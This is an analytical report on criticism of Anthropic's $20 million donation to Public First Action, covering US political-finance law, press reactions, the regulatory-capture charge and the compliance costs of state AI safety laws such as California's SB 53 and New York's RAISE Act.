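# Criticism of Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action

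## The donation and Anthropic's stated reasons

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a US political nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The midterm elections were less than nine months away, and other AI investors and executives had already given larger sums to a rival group that wants lighter rules. Anthropic presented the donation as part of an AI company's duty to the public. Critics saw a business paying for policies that would help it, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, an online tracker of political money. Some called it an attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulated companies turn regulation to their own benefit.

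Public First Action was then less than three months old. Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in November 2025. According to a news item reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies, they aimed to promote AI safeguards and counter a $100 million spending campaign by the tech industry. The nonprofit is the parent of the Public First network and sends money to its three political committees, the AI news outlet Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans and which, according to Citation Needed, registered with the election authorities on 25 November 2025. The third committee, Public First, supports candidates of both parties and registered on 12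 December.

On the day of the donation, Public First Action had not disclosed its other funding. By the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had given nothing further. Anthropic's February donation was therefore a little under a quarter of the total.

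### Education, lobbying or election spending

People have described the gift as a contribution to public education, as lobbying and as election spending. Each description has some basis, because US law's categories for political money do not match the way people ordinarily use these terms.

Public First Action is a nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The IRS requires such a group to work primarily for "social welfare", which can consist mainly of lobbying. The group may also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not its main activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report for Congress, explains that the public generally does not learn who the donors are. Journalists call political spending from undisclosed donors "dark money". The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation because Anthropic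 chose to announce it.

A super PAC, by contrast, exists to win elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against federal candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or a party, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money may still stay hidden. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. All three of the network's committees are super PACs.

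Registered lobbying is much narrower than either. The U.S. Code defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, government programs or nominations. A paid advocate becomes a "lobbyist" only after making more than one such contact and spending at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Speeches, articles and broadcast advertisements do not count. "Grassroots lobbying", or urging the public to press its legislators, does not count either, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). But under the tax rules for charities that Chung describes, appeals to the general public about legislation are lobbying. A television advertisement asking viewers to call their senator about an AI bill could thus be lobbying under the tax code but not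 under the disclosure law.

Anthropic also does registered lobbying, on a smaller scale. It spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The February donation was more than six times the 2025 total, and the 2026 figure is too small to include it, so the donation is not in Anthropic's lobbying reports. Critics can still fairly call it lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word.

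Reporters readily saw the donation as election spending. Birnbaum's story for Bloomberg was headlined *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, although the recipient was a nonprofit. The network gave some grounds for this reading. On the same day, Public First Action announced advertisements for Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, and Defending Our Values announced others for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator seeking re-election in Nebraska. A week later, the network's Democratic arm put $450,000 behind Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan, and Bloomberg again linked the spending to the company in the headline *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

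Even the advertisements are hard for outsiders to classify. A nonprofit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or attack their record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to file annually with the IRS, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The February announcement included no limit on how Public First Action could use the money. When it gave a second $20 million that July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

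### The case Anthropic made

Anthropic (2026) gave four reasons for the donation in a short post, *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*. Two are arguments for regulating AI soon, and two are for spending money on politics to bring about that regulation.

Anthropic's post began by describing how quickly AI had progressed, from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that complete complex tasks. Anthropic reported that it had repeatedly needed to redesign a hard hiring test for software engineers because each new model beat the old version. The post named two sources of danger. People can misuse the models, as they already do to automate cyberattacks and might later do to make weapons. The models can also act against users' intentions and beyond users' control. The hiring test is good evidence that capabilities were rising quickly, at least in programming, but it doesn't show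 how likely either danger is, and the post offered little evidence on that beyond the cyberattacks.

Anthropic next argued that government had not kept up. It wrote that there were "no official guardrails in place" and no federal framework in prospect. This was mostly accurate about federal legislation but too strong for the country as a whole, because some states had acted. NOTUS had reported two weeks before the donation that Bores, as a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote one of the first state AI safety laws. Anthropic's own policy list includes opposition to federal attempts to override state AI laws, which assumes that some of those laws are worth keeping.

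As evidence of public support, Anthropic cited "recent polling" in which 69% faulted the government for "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI." It did not name the poll, but the number and wording match Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an April 2025 survey of 1,562 adults in which 15% disagreed. That made the figure ten months old when Anthropic cited it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 74% when Quinnipiac repeated the question in March 2026.

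The poll shows general support for more regulation. It had no questions on chip exports or the relation between federal and state law, so it cannot show that the public wants Anthropic's program. The closest question was about business transparency, and 73% thought companies were not doing enough to be open about their use of AI. Another result from the 2025 survey is awkward for any AI company that offers to speak for the public. Only 5% thought that the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, while 37% thought they did not and 54% said they did not know enough to judge.

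Anthropic's last argument was that there were few organized efforts to mobilize people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. It didn't name any, but the obvious candidate was Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates of both parties who favor lighter AI rules. The group launched in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had a $100 million budget. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

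By early 2026, Leading the Future claimed that its super PACs and allied nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS reported that the main super PAC's official filing showed $50.3 million, nearly all of it from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group also claimed to have $70 million in hand, while Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the filings of the super PAC and its affiliates. Pledges and money held by the nonprofit arm, which does not report to the election commission, may account for the difference. Anthropic's point about the imbalance holds on either count, since its $20 million was 16% of the claimed sum and about 40% of the filed one.

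### Four priorities and three answers

Anthropic listed four policies that it expected Public First Action to pursue. The most general was transparency rules requiring companies that train the most capable models to show the public how they manage the risks. Anthropic wanted export controls on advanced AI chips to keep the United States ahead of "its authoritarian adversaries". It also wanted targeted rules on the dangers it considered nearest, which were AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

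The remaining priority was a federal framework for AI. Anthropic supported a "robust" framework and opposed preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards." Leading the Future also asks for a national framework, a phrase NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, which Congress had twice declined to do in 2025. Both sides could therefore campaign for "a federal standard", but they disagree about what should happen to state laws when the federal law is weak or missing. Anthropic's position is that the state laws should remain in force in that case.

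In the post, Anthropic also denied that the four policies were for its own benefit as a developer, a charge few people had yet had time to make. It argued that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also denied that the policies were meant to hold back smaller firms, saying that transparency rules, for example, should apply only to companies building the most powerful and dangerous models. It added that companies that build AI have a responsibility to help the technology serve the public good and "not just their own interests."

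Some of these answers are stronger than others. More scrutiny is a burden, but a company can still come out ahead if its competitors bear a heavier one, or if it was already doing most of what the rule requires. The promise about smaller developers is more useful because it is specific enough for anyone to check against the thresholds in a bill. The appeal to duty is a statement of motive, which outsiders cannot verify directly, and a purely self-interested company would have good reason to make the same appeal.

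### What the charge of capture claims

Regulatory capture has a loose meaning and a strict one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's loose definition, the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Anthropic's gift fits that definition if it has any effect at all, but so do Brockman's donations and the work of a nurses' union, so fitting it is not in itself a criticism. Critics of the donation need the stricter sense in *Brainrot* (2026), in which capture is bad because it moves regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of a particular group.

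There are reasons to take the worry about regulatory capture seriously in AI. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, capture is more likely where technology changes fast, where companies know much more than their regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn for advice to those with the knowledge, and in AI those are often the companies to be regulated. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

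Arguments about the donation tend to conflate three claims. One is that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it supports. Testing this requires evidence on what each policy would cost Anthropic and its competitors, and whether customers or investors would reward Anthropic for it. The answer could well differ between chip controls and transparency reports.

A separate claim is that Anthropic gave the money because it would benefit. A benefit alone does not establish that motive. An airline gains when stricter maintenance rules make people less afraid to fly, and its managers may also want to prevent crashes. Evidence of Anthropic's motive would have to come from internal documents, if any surface, or from how the company acts when a rule it has praised in general terms would hurt its interests in a specific case.

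The most serious claim is that the resulting rules would serve Anthropic instead of the public. It does not follow from the other two, because a donor's motives don't determine whether the law it pays for is good. A sincere donor might, for instance, mistake its own way of managing risk for the only responsible way. Testing the claim requires comparing the rules, including whom they bind and what they leave out, with what would otherwise have been in force. In February 2026 there was little to compare, because Anthropic had published goals but no bill text. The phrase "a robust federal AI governance framework" could describe a statute that constrained the company severely or one that it already satisfied.

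## Reactions in the first days

Few of the published responses in the first week accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or buying rules for its own benefit, and the most prominent accusation of this kind had been made four months earlier. Most news stories presented the donation as a move in a political fight, usually one with OpenAI, and others reported it with little comment. The policy commentators Neil Chilson, Dean Ball and Miles Brundage argued about Anthropic's tone, tactics and openness.

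### Money for candidates

Several outlets reported that the money was for candidates. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic would "back U.S. political candidates who support regulating the AI industry", citing the company's statement. Anthropic had written that Public First Action would support public education about AI and work with Republicans, Democrats and independents who shared its policy priorities, but the statement did not mention candidates or elections. Birnbaum's story, with its headline about a pledge to candidates, also treated the donation to the group as a donation to the people it supported.

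In February, both critics and defenders took Anthropic's gift to be an election donation, which was wrong at least for federal races. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that a spokesperson said in April that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Anthropic had left the restriction out of its announcement. The assumption was reasonable at the time, because Public First Action had announced advertisements for two Republican senators on the same day, and *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported for AFP that the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races.

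Other reports emphasized policy. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) called the company "an outlier in the industry" and "the poster child for regulating AI", and contrasted its priorities with those of competitors who wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. McNamee's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*, in the Australian outlet Capital Brief, briefly described the announcement and the two groups. Neither story quoted a critic of the gift, nor did Rozen's or Birnbaum's.

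### A fight with OpenAI

In passages quoted by Political Wire (2026), The New York Times wrote that the donation "effectively kicks off a new conflict between the rivals", Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that Anthropic was funding an operation "in opposition to super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors", and attributed the conflict to a disagreement about whether AI needs more safety rules. Other outlets picked up the description of a conflict between the two companies from the newspaper's story.

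Some outlets did not clearly distinguish OpenAI from its leaders. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) described OpenAI as a "top political spender". Keegan, in *Anthropic donates $20 million to pro-AI regulation PAC*, wrote that OpenAI itself had recently given to Leading the Future. The main super PAC's filing does not support this, since it shows that nearly all the money came from Greg Brockman and three other individuals. Semafor and Keegan also called Public First Action a super PAC, which made the two sides look more alike than they were.

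Futurism gave the most personal account, writing that Anthropic was "ramping up its war with bitter rival OpenAI". It noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other founders had left OpenAI over its direction. It also suggested that Anthropic's closing line, about companies serving more than "their own interests", could be a dig at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later became a for-profit corporation. That's possible, but the line could apply to any AI company, including Anthropic.

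There is little evidence for Futurism's further claim that Public First Action's purpose is to stop political power from concentrating in OpenAI. Keegan quotes the group describing its opponents as people who want to "buy their way out of sensible rule-making." Its first advertisements had little to do with OpenAI either. According to Birnbaum, those for Marsha Blackburn were about her work on children's online safety, and those for Pete Ricketts were about keeping AI chips from China.

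Pigman offered a more practical explanation for the gift, that Anthropic feared a repeat of the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign. That year a super PAC called Fairshake spent heavily against candidates skeptical of cryptocurrency, a tactic Pigman called "devastatingly effective". Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Fairshake, now helps lead Leading the Future, which was already running attack advertisements against Alex Bores in New York. Such a campaign can also silence politicians it never targets, because they see what happened to a colleague. If that was the worry, spending on the other side could be useful even if it never matched Leading the Future's, because it could show legislators that supporting AI rules would bring them some help as well as some attacks.

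Pigman attributed Leading the Future's claimed $125 million to "official filings", but those filings showed less than half that amount. Rozen correctly attributed the figure to the group's spokesperson.

A week after the announcement, Bloomberg called the Manhattan race a battleground for "rival AI companies pushing their own agendas". This was about as close as the news coverage came to saying that the companies were acting out of self-interest, though stories about rivals can easily give that impression. The agendas could be commercial or political, and the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI does not settle which. Transparency rules for the most capable models would bind both companies. Whether they would cost OpenAI more depends on what the rules require, and none of these stories tried to answer that question.

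### Tone, tactics and openness

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, objected that Anthropic's announcement treated disagreement as ignorance. *Anthropic's $20M Political Play*, an unsigned commentary from the same week, quotes his complaint about the "smugness too common in the AI x-risk community". "X-risk" is short for existential risk, here the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Chilson has long been skeptical of that idea.

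Chilson's complaint about Anthropic's wording is fair. Anthropic said that few organized efforts existed to mobilize "people and politicians who understand what's at stake in AI development", while "vast resources" had gone to political organizations "that oppose these efforts." It described its own side by what it understands and the other side only by its money and its opposition. That leaves no obvious place for someone like Chilson, who knows the subject and thinks the dangers are overstated. The passage does not literally call anyone ignorant, since a person could understand the stakes and still give money to Leading the Future.

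This criticism is less fair to the announcement as a whole, which also mentions politicians who "share the same policy priorities", and well-informed people can disagree about priorities. But Anthropic also described the group's work as "public education about AI", which seems to imply that people who learn more will come to agree with the company. *Anthropic's $20M Political Play* asks what would happen if well-informed legislators decided that AI development should slow down dramatically, or that no private company should build such powerful systems. It doubts that education paid for by the industry often leads people to those conclusions. It adds that a senator who asks whether AI will eliminate jobs in their home state is representing voters and does not need correcting.

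Chilson's objection is most serious if Anthropic sincerely believes everything it wrote, because a donor who attributes opposition to a lack of understanding has less reason to check whether the opponents are right. Rules could then drift away from the public interest without anyone intending it.

Dean Ball thought the donation was a tactical blunder because it would harm Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. According to Gizmodo, Ball is a Republican and a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank, and he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025.

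Futurism called the gift a "bold and risky escalation" and pointed out that OpenAI's president was a top donor to Trump, while officials had already attacked Anthropic for opposing Trump's proposal to suspend state AI laws. Supporting Republicans was not sure to reduce the risk. Rozen noted that Blackburn, a Republican, had opposed the attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws.

Whether the donation was a blunder depends on how much goodwill Anthropic had left to lose, which by February was probably not much, and on where AI rules get made. Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws despite White House pressure, so a company that wanted to keep those laws might reasonably care more about legislators than about the president's advisers. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and insisted that others not do business with it. That showed how much harm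 the administration's hostility could do, but the dispute was over the terms on which the military could use Claude, so it is weak evidence that the donation caused that harm. Ball, who called the episode a "death rattle of the old republic," took Anthropic's side in the dispute.

Ball's argument is weak evidence against a purely commercial motive. If the donation angered the officials who buy AI systems and decide where advanced chips may go, it served the company's commercial interests poorly. But companies often misjudge politics, and a company might also accept a bad year or two with one administration for the sake of laws that will outlast it.

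Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, defended the donation. He contrasted Anthropic, which had given openly and as a company, with OpenAI, which distanced itself from the donations of its president, Greg Brockman. Gizmodo reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

Brundage had a point about responsibility. An employee or customer who dislikes what Public First Action does can complain to Anthropic, which donated in its own name and published its reasons. OpenAI will tell anyone who objects to Leading the Future that the money was Brockman's own, even though the company stands to gain from lighter rules just as it would if it had paid. Keegan's mistake about who had donated suggests that the public finds it hard to distinguish Brockman's money from OpenAI's.

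Still, Anthropic was only partly open, since it did not reveal the restriction on its money until April. The legal requirements were also the reverse of Brundage's contrast, since Brockman's gift to a super PAC had to be disclosed and Anthropic's gift to a nonprofit did not. Anthropic deserves more credit because its announcement was voluntary, but other donors to Public First Action were free not to disclose their gifts.

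Being open about a donation doesn't answer a charge of self-interest, because a company can openly pay for rules that favor it. Anthropic and Brockman both appealed to the public good. Brockman told Wired that what mattered most was getting AI right and "making that benefit everyone", which is close to what Anthropic wrote about its own duty. But they were funding opposite policies, so their appeals alone don't show which of them was serving the public.

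### The charge of capture

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture predated the donation. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Pigman repeated the accusation in February as background to the donation. The stories by Rozen, Birnbaum, McNamee, Axios, Semafor and Futurism did not mention capture. Some critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was asking for too little.

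*Anthropic's $20M Political Play* called the donation itself "textbook regulatory capture, just with better branding." The commentary is factually unreliable. For instance, it quotes Anthropic as saying a sentence about "informed policy" that does not appear in the announcement. But its argument does not depend on that quotation, and it explains more fully than any of the news stories how capture might work.

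In that account, an industry pays for "education" that teaches officials to see problems as the industry does. Those officials then write rules that established companies can manage but newcomers cannot. Anthropic has a head start in safety work and has built its brand on it, so rules requiring extensive testing, or research into how models work internally, would hurt its competitors more. The gift would also serve as marketing, because each briefing from Public First Action would remind people that Anthropic is the company that cares about AI governance.

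The author then weakens the "textbook" claim considerably, writing, "I'm not saying that's the plan. I'm saying that's the structure of the incentives". This means only that Anthropic could benefit, and leaves open why the company donated and whether the public would lose by it. The rules in the argument also differ from those Anthropic had asked for. The announcement called for transparency and for targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but did not mention compulsory testing or research into models' inner workings. The point about marketing is stronger because it does not depend on what the rules turn out to be. The author accepts, though, that the message about Anthropic "might actually be true" and also serve the company's commercial interests.

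The commentary does propose a useful test: whether Public First Action ever takes a position that Anthropic would rather avoid, such as support for a safety rule that would slow Anthropic down along with its competitors. Its warning about an arms race is less convincing. The author wrote that Anthropic had "opened that door" and asked what would happen if OpenAI responded with $50 million, but Leading the Future's four main donors had already given that much before Anthropic gave anything.

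## The charge that safety rules would shut out smaller rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and wrote that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported for Bloomberg. The reasoning is that safety rules cost money, which a large company can pay more easily than a small one, so a large company that campaigns for them may be asking the government to remove its competition. If that is right, Anthropic's $20 million helped pay for a barrier to new companies.

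### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's replies

Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Clark's post described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Clark's words explain the charge of "fear-mongering" in Sacks's reply but hardly explain its mention of startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a transparency law for AI developers that the governor had signed about two weeks earlier. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said after it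 passed that it could "live with it".

Others had already made this argument. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* responded that if he got his way, Anthropic "would face less competition". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused the company of trying to "pull the ladder up" on new firms by endorsing laws that add liability and disclosure costs.

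Anthropic did help advance state regulation, but "principally responsible" overstated its role. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks, so opposition went far beyond one company.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared them to labels on food and medicine. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei wrote in a statement that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

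The point about customers applies only to the many startups that pay Anthropic to build products on Claude. Others train their own models, or adapt ones they downloaded for free, and compete with Anthropic. A rule that made training more expensive would push young companies toward renting a model, which would benefit Anthropic. The exemption is the better reply because it would protect both kinds of startup.

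People on both sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, the investor who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, which holds a stake in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from startups. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan made a more political complaint, that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. That complaint has some merit, since most of the leading American AI companies are based there.

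After the February donation, critics made the same charge against Anthropic's wider campaign for safety rules. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, the New York Post reported that lawmakers were calling the safety campaign a disguised power grab. It also quoted the technology policy analyst James Andrew Lewis on how regulation hinders competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported approvingly that Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also asked whether the companies "just want regulation to cement their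 market position".

The obvious answer to Sacks's September question is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors who don't, and the danger remains. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But a company that merely wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same law, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

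George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly serves them. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new entrants or hamper substitutes for its product. The industry gains a great deal from such favors while each customer loses only a little, so only the industry organizes. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

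Stigler's theory does not fit the donation neatly, because the AI industry is divided. Leading the Future's donors gave more than Anthropic did, and a federal law that canceled state AI rules would also favor an industry, so anyone who suspects Anthropic on Stigler's grounds should suspect those donors too.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then charge more or produce less, which raises the market price. The company profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

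For example, a company might sell 100 million units at $10 each, with costs of $8 a unit, for a profit of $200 million. A new rule adds 10 cents to the company's unit cost and 50 cents to its smaller rivals' unit costs, and the market price rises by 30 cents. If its sales hold steady, the company now earns $2.20 a unit, or $220 million. Its profit has risen by $20 million even after paying $10 million to comply, and no rival has had to go out of business.

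That example depends on costs that rise with output, and many AI safety costs do not. Writing a safety report costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the expense gives a small rival little reason to raise its price. A fixed cost instead hurts competition by causing a small company to leave the market or never enter it, so the size of the cost matters a great deal for AI rules.

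Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) describes how two groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for different reasons. Baptists objected to the sales on moral grounds, which gave the bans a respectable argument, while bootleggers sold more when the shops were closed. Marc Andreessen, later one of Leading the Future's main donors, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, casting the executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers.

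Anthropic is an unusual bootlegger because it makes the moral argument itself and announces its donations. The rules it supports could still do some good, just as a ban on Sunday alcohol sales may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it.

### A compliance cost of $10 million

If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork, it would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. The amount is invented, but any fixed cost would have the same effect.

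| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $7 billion | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The largest company in the table has about the same revenue as Anthropic did, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the same law would have cost it almost ten times as large a share of revenue. For the smallest company, a cost equal to a fifth of revenue could be reason enough not to train a model.

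With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the heaviest burden relative to revenue falls on companies just above the threshold. A developer earning $600 million would pay 1.7% of its revenue, more than 100 times the share the largest company would pay. That is a real disadvantage, but it is unlikely to close a healthy business. The share would also shrink quickly if the company grew fast. Anthropic's own revenue rate, for example, rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

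Crossing the line from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take a company from owing nothing to owing the full $10 million, or 2% of its revenue. Some companies might respond by holding back their growth for a while or selling themselves to a larger competitor. Legislators could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties.

If Anthropic kept half of every extra dollar of sales, it would need $20 million in additional sales, or 0.03% of $68 billion, to recover its compliance cost. Critics are therefore right that extra sales from such a rule could cover the cost of complying with it. But a gain this small is poor evidence of why Anthropic wants the rule, since almost any AI law would change its sales by more than that.

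### What California and New York require

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers," companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

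Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a short report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. The law does not require any company to hire outside testers, so complying probably costs a small developer far less than the $10 million in the example.

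New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, was originally tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

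The first version of the RAISE Act, which was based on spending, would have covered a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little. The amended version uses revenue instead, so such a startup would be exempt from its main duties. Well-funded startups like this are among the newcomers most likely to challenge Anthropic, so the amended act would be a poor way to protect Anthropic from them.

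The fines do favor larger companies somewhat. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and about 0.0015% for one that earns $68 billion. Anthropic has since proposed a rule less favorable to itself, under which fines would take the same share of revenue from every company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company's June 2026 framework for federal law would tie penalties to global annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations.

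Sacks's charge and the "ladder" complaint are weak descriptions of these two state laws, because the laws require little of small developers and penalize only large ones.

### Thresholds that can move

An exemption protects startups only as long as it stays in place, and Anthropic has changed its proposals. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic presented these as examples and invited startups to comment. For a company at the revenue cutoff, a $10 million compliance cost would equal a tenth of annual revenue.

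By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that federal rules cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue cutoff was five times the one in Anthropic's first proposal, but the computing threshold was a tenth of California's.

Sacks focused on the computing threshold. After a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, he conceded that parts of it might make sense if they applied only to "true frontier companies". But he warned, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the point after Amodei's November essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could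 Raise Costs* put the threshold at about a hundredth of the computing power behind leading models.

A rough calculation supports part of his case. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. The cost rises to about $140 million at California's threshold and $1.4 billion at the scale of the leading models. A $10 million compliance cost would add roughly 70% to the cheapest run and less than 1% to the most expensive. Many companies can afford to train a model for $14 million, and more will be able to as chips improve.

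Most of those companies would still be exempt under the June framework, which applies only to companies that meet a financial condition as well as the computing threshold. A startup with $50 million in revenue would be exempt however large its model, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. For a startup that did, a $10 million cost would be less than 1% of its research budget. Sacks's warning would come true if Congress dropped the financial condition or if many companies grew past it. In the second case, the law would burden businesses that had already succeeded rather than shut out small rivals, though that would still be a reasonable complaint.

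Exemptions also raise a safety concern. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time and suggests that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make sense.

If small companies can build dangerous models, exempting them from a safety law leaves some of the danger in place, while covering them imposes costs they can't easily bear. A government could ease this conflict by paying to test small developers' models. Without such help, even a regulator with no interest in Anthropic's profits would sometimes have to choose the rule that favors large companies.

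### Testing, delays and open models

Anthropic asked for transparency in its February announcement. Four months later, it released a framework that included mandatory independent testing and government power to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. These measures cost more than publishing a safety plan, so the charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for the framework than for the laws in California and New York. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* calls compulsory outside audits "a textbook regulatory moat."

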